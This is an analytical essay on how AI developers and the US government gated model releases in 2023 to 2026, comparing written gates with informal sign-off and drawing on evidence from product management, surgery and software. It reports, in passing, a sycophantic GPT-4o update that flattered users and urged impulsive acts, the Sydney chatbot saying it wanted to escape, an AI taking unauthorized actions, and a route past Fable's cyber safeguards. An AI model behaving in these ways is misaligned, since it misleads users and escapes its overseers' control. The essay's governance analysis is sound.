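In November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had justified dropping the commitment by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead" (Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). By Amodei's account, competitors were still close behind when Anthropic delayed the model, so a company can evidently slow down under competition without a rule that forces it to.

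The Mythos delay supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. This was the longest delay in the table, yet none of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers people using a model for cyberattacks.

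Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay does not show that binding rules are unnecessary. It shows that a company will accept a delay it considers bearable, but binding rules matter most when a delay is more burdensome than that. Karnofsky estimated that the old policy could have required a pause of years.

Conditions in 2026 also made delay unusually easy. OpenAI had paused training twice, the leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development, and voters and politicians were demanding caution. A company loses less by slowing down when its rivals do the same. It is not yet known whether Anthropic or OpenAI would hold back a valuable model if rivals were speeding up and the public had lost interest.

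Amodei doesn't think self-regulation is enough either. He is open to a law that restricts the computing power available for AI research, but he prefers one that blocks inadequately protected models, because that would reward companies for making their technology safer. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, replied to the essay that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

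An internal company rule can also be binding without a law or a public threshold. During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This gave the product teams a reason to finish the security work quickly. Of all the delays in the table, this one has the clearest evidence of written conditions for ending it.

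### Have companies kept their other commitments?

A handful of decisions at two companies can't show how AI developers usually treat their promises. In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, used a detailed scoring guide based on eight of these commitments to assess what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

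Wang and colleagues could score only public information, so a company may have received a zero for security because it protects its weights badly or because it keeps its methods secret. Either way, the public cannot check the promise. The scores predate the decisions of 2026, and they measure how fully companies reported on their commitments, not whether a commitment ever changed a release.

The commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 are closer to a release gate. The signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their rules by the Paris summit in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR's comparison of safety policies lists twelve that have published such rules. xAI had only a draft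 ready for Paris and published the final version about six months later, though it had promised it within three.

Companies have also delayed or skipped safety reports, arguing that a model didn't need one yet. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish any safety documentation until about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI may have been right, since GPT-4.1 was less capable than some of its other models. But in both cases, the company responsible for the report also decided whether the release required one.

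## What has happened when approval was informal or the gate was bypassed?

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint release gate, the Deployment Safety Board, before most AI companies published any safety rules. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and defined capability thresholds that trigger a review. The review takes place before a frontier model's first release or its use in another product, and includes finding out what the model can do. GPT-4 was one of the models they reviewed.

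In 2026, two disputes about this board came up in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Both concern people who allegedly bypassed a gate or tried to.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot in India before launching it more widely in February 2023. It did not at first disclose the test or what it had learned from users there, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. After the launch, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, it wanted to escape the search engine and it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently run into the chatbot's faults months earlier.

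The more serious claim is that the test used GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. The New Yorker reported this in April 2026 after more than 100 interviews and a review of internal documents. As summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the concerns that led them to remove him briefly in 2023.

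Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model in the test did not pose a huge risk, but that the precedent mattered. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that OpenAI probably had a better approach to safety than Musk's company, xAI. That comparison has no bearing on whether Microsoft had approval, though it may be relevant to Musk's lawsuit.

Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 also doesn't show whether the review came before the Indian test, because it gives no date. The board could have reviewed the model between the test and the public launch.

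If The New Yorker's account is right, the board had a written trigger but no means of enforcing it. OpenAI could object, but Microsoft ran Bing and could release the model on its own. A review might not have found the chatbot's faults, since some emerged only when real users tried it. But it might have required the Bing team to report those users' complaints to someone who could delay the wider launch.

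### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

In video testimony shown in court on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that, according to the legal department, a new model did not have to go through the safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati testified that she checked with Jason Kwon, then head of the legal department, and found that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing." To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, also accused Altman of dishonesty about this launch in her own deposition.

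Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, makes the stronger allegation that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume this was true, and the expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct. But the expert had no knowledge of the events, and Murati says the review took place.

OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman's lawyers complained in a court filing that his cross-examination included "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" (Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*). Neither response explains what the legal department had decided about the model. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon, although Murati's "no" suggests she didn't think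 so.

A written exemption would have prevented much of this argument. GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper, faster relative of a model the board already knew, so it was reasonable to ask whether it needed a new review. If an exemption had counted only when the legal department signed it, Murati could have asked to see the document instead of having to compare what two executives told her.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

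### The short testing of GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a live demonstration timed to upstage Google, which was about to announce new Gemini chatbot features. Sources familiar with OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that the company was under relentless pressure to launch products. The Washington Post, in a report that the Sun Journal appears to have reprinted, said OpenAI had squeezed safety testing into about a week. An OpenAI representative replied that the preparedness team, which tests for severe risks, had the full support of top executives.

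The launch date is on record, but the account of the pressure comes from unsworn statements to journalists. Executives could also have sincerely supported the team and still given it too little time.

OpenAI had already published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, so this was not a case of informal sign-off. But when a company fixes a launch date, any delay in finishing the model usually shortens testing. Suppose testers plan one week of automated tests followed by a two-week study with human experts. If the model arrives two weeks late and the launch date doesn't move, they can run only the automated tests. The model may pass every test they complete, and the company can truthfully say it tested the model before release. A gate can guard against this by requiring a minimum period between the final version of a model and its launch.

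### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI itself described the best-documented failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it gave ChatGPT users a GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Offline tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a trial, a small number of ChatGPT users seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

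OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though its measurements were positive. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, three days after completing the rollout, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

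OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included a standard against sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

The trial with users had a less obvious weakness, which was that it judged the model by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on those ratings, and it thinks this signal probably made the model more agreeable. A model trained to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the trial whether or not its answers were good for people. Adding more users would have measured approval more precisely without revealing this problem.

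This case is good evidence for informal judgement, because OpenAI's only warning came from testers who noticed a problem that every formal measurement had missed.

But the decision to launch was also a judgement, because OpenAI had no rule for when the testers and the measurements disagreed. It weighed them case by case and chose wrongly. The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style, so the people deciding could not easily tell how serious the problem was.

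It would also help to know how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers are uneasy about 4 of those 5 and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 4 of their 23 warnings (17%) would be correct. A company that blocked an update after every warning would stop almost five sound updates for each faulty one. If it instead tested for two more days after each warning, it would do 46 days of extra testing and have a good chance of catching the four faulty updates.

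OpenAI responded by giving these impressions formal weight. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some launches so volunteers could give direct feedback.

The new rule is written, but it still depends on judgement. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or how strongly, so a team under pressure could decide that "slightly off" isn't enough. But the team would now have to treat the objection as a possible reason to stop. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour is at least consistent with the promise.

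### Government approval by request

In 2026, the US government began to influence releases without a public standard for doing so.

| When (2026) | What the government did | Authority | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos | None specified | None |
| 12 June | Required a licence for foreign nationals to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Export control law | None |
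| Late June | Asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | A request | None |
| August | Finished a voluntary framework for examining models before release | Executive order of 2 June | None; the threshold is classified |

Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to a preview of Mythos in April and wanted to raise the number to about 120. White House officials objected on security grounds. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the added organisations without hampering the government's use of the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The government was thus both an informal safety reviewer and a customer that wanted to keep its share of the computing power.

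The security concern had some basis. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, report that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They also quote an official confirming the White House's objection.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that the White House had no specific authority to block Anthropic from widening access to Mythos and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the government's request not to widen access, at the risk of worsening its already poor relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The request also makes it less clear how voluntary Anthropic's delay of Mythos was, because it covered part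 of that period.

### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

The government went further on 12 June, when officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Axios report summarised by Demir (2026) in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*. A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 pm barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

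The two sides disagree about what went wrong. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It says other public models could find them too, and that the government's letter gave no specifics about its concern.

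Accounts may differ on whether the government had approved the release. Demir quotes a source who says Anthropic had completed testing with the government and received approval to deploy Fable. In its statement, Anthropic says only that the government helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. If officials did approve the model, they have not published the terms, so outsiders can't tell what the approval covered or what would justify withdrawing it.

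Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The legal basis became public only when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework plausible but noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

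Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in the order's legal basis. One rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Even if the models fall under that law, someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated this kind of remote computing as a service outside its export rules.

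The government's best reply is that foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. This is probably not enough, according to the essay, because the export rules don't treat sharing the version of a program that a computer runs with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

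The conditions for lifting the order were as vague as the reasons for imposing it. According to Fortune (2026), officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. Anthropic's chief executive took a hands-off role in the talks, which helped reduce friction. Who took part would have mattered less if there had been a published test for lifting the restrictions.

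On 26 June, the government allowed some US companies to use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). That week it also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with approval for one customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models around the end of the month. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to develop protocols with the government and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

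Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. He said it followed the government's own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call that a press report had suggested was the cause. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process (S&P Global (2026)), which makes that process less voluntary.

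### A classified threshold

That process comes from an executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter. Officials must develop a test of models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then offer the government access for up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

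The testing process and the threshold are classified. Officials will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework is not classified, but in August the administration had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the "trusted partners" with early access would be.

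Publishing the questions in a test of hacking ability would let developers train their models on the answers, and might show attackers what to try. But the government could publish the threshold in general terms without publishing the test, as OpenAI does with its definition of Critical cyber ability.

A classified threshold is still better than none, because officials have to settle on a level before they apply it. But a company that doesn't know the level can't prepare for it, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat rivals equally. Equal treatment matters in Anthropic's case because the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities, and that the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order. The order may have been justified, but without a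 published standard the government could not easily show that it would treat another company the same way.

### The case for informal judgement

Informal decisions can be much faster, and a few hours can matter when a released model is causing harm. The government went from its first call to a binding letter in less than four and a half hours, while a new regulation with public comment would normally take months. OpenAI likewise changed GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night.

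Speed is a weaker argument for approving a release informally. Users keep their current model while a company waits to launch a new one, so the delay usually causes no more than a lost sale or a later start. The argument is stronger when the new version fixes a dangerous fault in the old one.

Experienced people also know things that are hard to turn into a test. OpenAI's expert testers had worked with its models for a long time and could tell that something had changed before they could say what. Such judgement can also protect a written gate. By her own account, Murati doubted what Altman had told her about the legal department and checked.

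Informal judgement can also catch faults that nobody has listed, which is especially useful when a new kind of model fails in a new way.

These are good reasons to let knowledgeable people stop or question a release without first proving that it missed a criterion. They are weaker reasons to let a senior person waive a review, as Altman allegedly tried to do. Even the power to stop a release informally is somewhat risky if the person who holds it has other interests, as the April dispute over computing power showed.

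### Known failures are a biased sample

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong, someone sued, or employees talked to journalists. Informal approvals that worked rarely get this attention, so a list of known failures can't show how often informal approval fails.

Suppose companies approve 1,000 releases informally and 10 go badly, while 100 releases pass through written gates and 2 go badly. A journalist who collected the failures would find 10 informal cases and only 2 from written gates, even though the failure rate would be 1% for informal approval and 2% for written gates. Comparing the rates would also be unfair if companies used written gates mainly for their riskiest releases.

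Failures that follow informal approvals may also be undercounted. These approvals leave few records, so a company may never connect a later failure with the decision that allowed it. The public would know much less about the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo without sworn testimony.

The OpenAI cases are also limited as evidence because the company had some formal review process in all of them. According to the various accounts, Microsoft ignored the process, Altman misdescribed it, a launch date limited the time for it, and in April 2025 it lacked the right test. The cases are better evidence of how a written gate can fail than of what happens without one.

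Outsiders can't judge the testers' instincts without knowing what the testers thought of the launches that went well. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. It described what testers thought of the one it withdrew, but not whether any of the others had also felt slightly off.

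## What do studies from other fields show about formal gates?

No widely known study has randomly assigned many similar AI releases to written gates or informal sign-off and counted the failures, which would be a fair way to compare the two. Frontier developers release too few comparable models for such a trial, and none is likely to choose at random how carefully it reviews a model.

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes a smaller experiment. Researchers would fix the model and its uses beforehand, then run the same system with and without gates. They would measure how often the gates block safe systems and how often they pass risky ones. They would still need a way to determine which systems were risky without relying on the gates.

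The closest thing to a test of formal gates concerns single answers. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) examines systems that generate an answer, check it and decide whether to release it. A statistical rule, fixed in advance, held back each answer until enough favourable evidence had built up. On tasks the system could not do, the rule released nothing, while two simpler rules of thumb released answers 23% and 77% of the time. The statistical rule still released answers on 77% of the tasks the system could do, so it didn't avoid errors just by refusing every answer. However, the study did not include a manager waiting to launch the answers or anyone who could waive the rule.

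There is less evidence about approval by people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, finds only "directional support" for human gates and no strong evidence. Its author checked an approval queue in one of their own systems, and it failed. Because a gate may only record that someone clicked a button, the guide recommends following a proposed action to its final effect to see whether a rejection blocks every route and whether a changed action needs new approval.

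Researchers in other fields have studied gates for much longer, though usually with different goals.

### Managers who keep a failing product

A gate doesn't help if the person in charge won't stop a bad project. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) describes experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias towards continuing with a failing new product. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of them chose to continue, depending on the version of the experiment. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop.

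Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five remedies. Neither better information nor asking managers to commit at launch to their own stopping rule reduced the bias much. Managers may have written lenient rules for themselves because they were still optimistic at launch. Committing to a ready-made rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better still, but no remedy removed the bias completely.

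The later experiment by Biyalogorsky and colleagues helps explain when a new person is useful. Participants read about a company that had spent $2.5 million on machinery to make a valve for trucks. Two years after launch, an unfixable production fault had held down sales, and the company would do better to sell the machinery. Some participants had chosen to launch the valve and then managed it. Others had only given their boss an anonymous forecast before the launch and had since worked on something else.

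Of the 130 participants who had neither opposed the launch nor forecast failure, 68 (52%) kept the valve. Those who had made the launch decision were more likely to keep it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for participants' current beliefs about the valve. The main problem was that people who had started with a high opinion of the valve gave too little weight to the bad news. A new reviewer who had spent months hearing how good it was might make the same mistake.

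Replacing a decision-maker can have less effect if the new one feels even a small personal connection to the old one. In four experiments described in strategy+business, newcomers tended to stick with a predecessor's failing decision if they felt linked to that person, for example by knowing that they shared a birthday.

A stopping rule can also backfire. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave business students a similar valve case and told half of them that the product needed a market share of at least 25%. Its share was 23.75%. Among students who had played no part in the launch, 22 of the 32 who were told about the minimum chose to continue the project, compared with 11 of the 31 who were not told. In a second experiment, the share fell to 9.5%. More than half of the students who had been told to end the project if its share fell below 10% continued anyway.

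Liang's explanation is that the minimum gave people an easier goal than the company's original target. A product just below the minimum looked nearly successful, although the original plan had called for much more. These were classroom exercises, and Liang didn't test how close to the minimum a product had to be for the effect to appear. The students could also ignore the rule, which they couldn't do if a gate automatically put a project on hold after a narrow miss.

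How the first decision is presented may also matter. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented projects as real options, meaning staged investments that the company could abandon later. People who had made the first decision then took bad news more seriously and were less likely to continue. In that setting, keeping the same decision-maker was an advantage. This is encouraging for funding gates, which also divide an investment into stages, but only if the people involved see stopping as part of the original plan.

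Companies can let doubtful projects pass gates without anyone openly breaking a rule. *Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of the former phone maker Sony Ericsson, found that managers had trouble disproving a project's business case early on because so much was uncertain. Better information was available later, but by then managers were focused on finishing the phone and less interested in updating the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the extra attention seemed to make cancellation less likely. The researchers found the same pattern at a second company.

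These findings give AI developers at least one lesson, which is that someone who does not share the training team's expectations should judge a model's awkward results, because the people who trained it have good reasons to believe in it. But in the experiments, the right decision was known to be to stop losing money. People may disagree about the right decision for an AI release, and a company can make money from a model that harms others.

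### Strict gates and unfamiliar products

A gate can also stop a team from learning. *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008) reports a survey of 120 projects that had used gates. Projects that repeatedly faced strict, objective criteria were less flexible, and teams on inflexible projects more often failed to learn what they needed to know. When the product was novel, this failure was associated with poorer sales. The problem was worse when the technology was changing fast, and letting projects through conditionally did not help.

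For example, a team might commit at the first gate to building a phone with a keyboard. Six months later customers want touchscreens, but switching would make the team miss the next gate's deadline, so it finishes the keyboard phone on time.

The survey can't show that strict gates caused the poor results. Companies may use stricter gates on projects that already look troubled, and people who remember a product as a failure may also remember its rules as unreasonable. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, a survey of 72 engineering managers in the car industry, is more favourable to gates. It found that companies had adapted theirs to make development more efficient without giving up much novelty.

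Even researchers who favour gates acknowledge that the evidence is weak. *Best Practices in the Idea‐to‐Launch* reports a study of 211 businesses and notes the "lack of hard evidence" on which way of governing gates works best. The study looks for practices that distinguish the top performers, but these may be a result of success, since successful companies can afford more elaborate procedures. Robert Cooper, who developed the stage-gate model, argues with Zhao in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (2026) that AI has shortened development so much that companies should now use gates to learn as quickly as possible instead of aiming for perfect investment decisions.

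AI changes quickly, so the warning about inflexibility is relevant, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer fixing its tests in advance. But poor sales are a different problem from a dangerous release, and we can't tell from Sethi and Iqbal's survey whether a fixed limit on acceptable harm would slow learning.

### The surgical checklist

The best-known success of a written procedure comes from surgery. In 2008, eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, began using a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Staff went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed, for instance, that they had the right patient and had left no sponge inside.

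*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before surgical teams began using the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the results. Along with the document, each hospital had a local leader, support from its management, staff training and a full-time data collector. The researchers also told the local leaders where their hospitals were falling short.

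The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Staff carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. If the extra 23% of patients had started with an average risk of complications, and carrying out all six steps had prevented every one, complications would have fallen by about 2.5 percentage points. They actually fell by 4 points. The rest of the fall might have come from better teamwork, from patients who received five steps instead of three, or from something unrelated to the checklist.

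A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, starting in July 2010, how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
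|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out a fall in deaths as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller one. The measured fall, if real, amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in the three months after adoption.

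About 60% of the Ontario patients had outpatient procedures, which tend to be less risky, so a checklist had less room to help them. But Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients or inpatients, and they got similar results with longer or shorter periods.

Another explanation is that hospitals adopted the checklist without really following it. Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in at least 99% of operations in early 2013. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. They found that teams went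 through the checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it wasn't.

Suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 45% when a team uses it properly, but only one team in five does. Deaths would then fall by 9% overall, from 0.71% to 0.65%, as they did in Ontario. A checklist that cut deaths by only 9% and that every team used properly would give the same figures. A reported compliance rate of 99% doesn't show which explanation is right.

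Later studies haven't settled the matter:

- *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies, includes one from Scotland in which deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms.
- Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, analysed 70,639 operations at a hospital in Chile and found lower mortality after the checklist.
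- *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies with mixed results. In one American study, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections across all the operations studied hardly changed.

Most of this research compares patients treated before and after a hospital adopted the checklist, so a general improvement in surgery can look like an effect of the checklist.

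Some hospitals have tried to change how teams behave instead of just requiring the form. The *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describe a twelve-part programme in South Carolina in which each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. Participation was voluntary, so the hospitals that joined may already have been more committed to safety. Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, argue that the process for showing compliance can itself be dangerous.

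An AI developer can fill in a form without doing the work just as easily as a hospital can. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its release rules should therefore look at test logs and watch a rollback drill, as well as count completed forms. However, the size of the benefit from the surgical checklist can't be used to estimate the benefit of release gates. The checklist reminds a team to do things that doctors already know are useful, and the team can fix most omissions on the spot. At a release gate, reviewers have to judge whether a new system is safe enough, often without an agreed test, and failing may delay the release by months.

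### Approval boards in software

In software, some of the best-known evidence is against formal approval. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, describes early findings from DORA, a research programme now owned by Google that surveys people who build and run software. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released changes less often, took longer to deliver them and were slower to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on colleagues' reviews, or had no approval process at all, performed better.

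The explanation in *Accelerate* is that a board far from the work can't understand a complicated change well enough to predict whether it will break something. Delays may also lead teams to save up changes and release them together. If the system crashes after a release of 50 changes, engineers have 50 possible causes to investigate.

But the survey shows only a correlation, and it relies on people's reports about their own teams. A bank where 20% of changes fail might set up a board and see the rate drop to 10%, while a company with a simple website and no board has always had a rate of 10%. A survey of both companies would then find no difference, although the board had halved the bank's failures. The failure rate also counts a broken menu and a lost database equally, so a board that prevented only the worst failures might not lower the rate much.

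DORA's results are a good reason not to send every small change to an AI product before a distant committee. Peer review and automatic tests may be better for changes that a team can reverse in minutes. The results are less useful as a guide to releasing a model's weights, which the developer can't take back. A software failure is also usually obvious because something stops working, while a model that helps someone plan an attack may appear to be working perfectly.

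### Passing a gate with unfinished tests

Gates in large engineering projects often have detailed criteria, but projects still reach them with work unfinished. In that case, a waiver can be sensible. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2017), in *Assessment of Back-Up Plan, Delay, and Waiver Options at Project Gate Reviews*, studied two examples from an offshore project by the oil company BP.

In the first case, BP had not finished testing a tool for inspecting underwater pipes. Waiting for the test would have delayed production by about three months and cost $25 million. The team thought it had at least a 70% chance of finishing the tool by the next gate, and a failure would have cost another $19.5 million. A waiver had the lowest expected cost. The gate committee granted one, and the tool passed its test within two quarters.

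The second waiver is harder to defend. The team wanted to use a new control unit for underwater valves but had not completed its pressure test. Developing the unit would cost $2.1 million. If it failed, changing plans later would cost $35 million, including the delay. With a probability $p$ that the unit would work, the expected cost in millions of dollars was

$$2.1 + 35(1-p)$$

A proven alternative would cost $5.8 million, so the new unit was the better choice only if its chance of success was above 89%. The technical specialists put the chance at 80% and the project managers at 50%, which gives expected costs of $9.1 million and $19.6 million. The team still requested a waiver and received it. Olechowski and colleagues found that the team had focused on its budget for the current phase and paid too little attention to what a failure would cost later. The new unit may have offered better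 backup if something broke, but the team didn't mention this in its waiver application.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has reported for decades that the Defense Department lets weapons programmes into full development before their main technologies are mature. In the GAO's 2006 assessment of major weapons programmes, research and development costs had grown by about 35% on average in programmes that began with immature technology, compared with about 5% in those that began with mature technology.

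Immature technology probably wasn't the only cause of the overruns. The most ambitious weapons tend to need new technology and would be hard to build in any case. The GAO also blames the way the department funds programmes, because managers who promise a lot and admit few doubts are more likely to get money. In 2006 Congress began requiring an official to certify, before full development, that a programme's technology had worked in a relevant environment, though it allowed waivers for national security.

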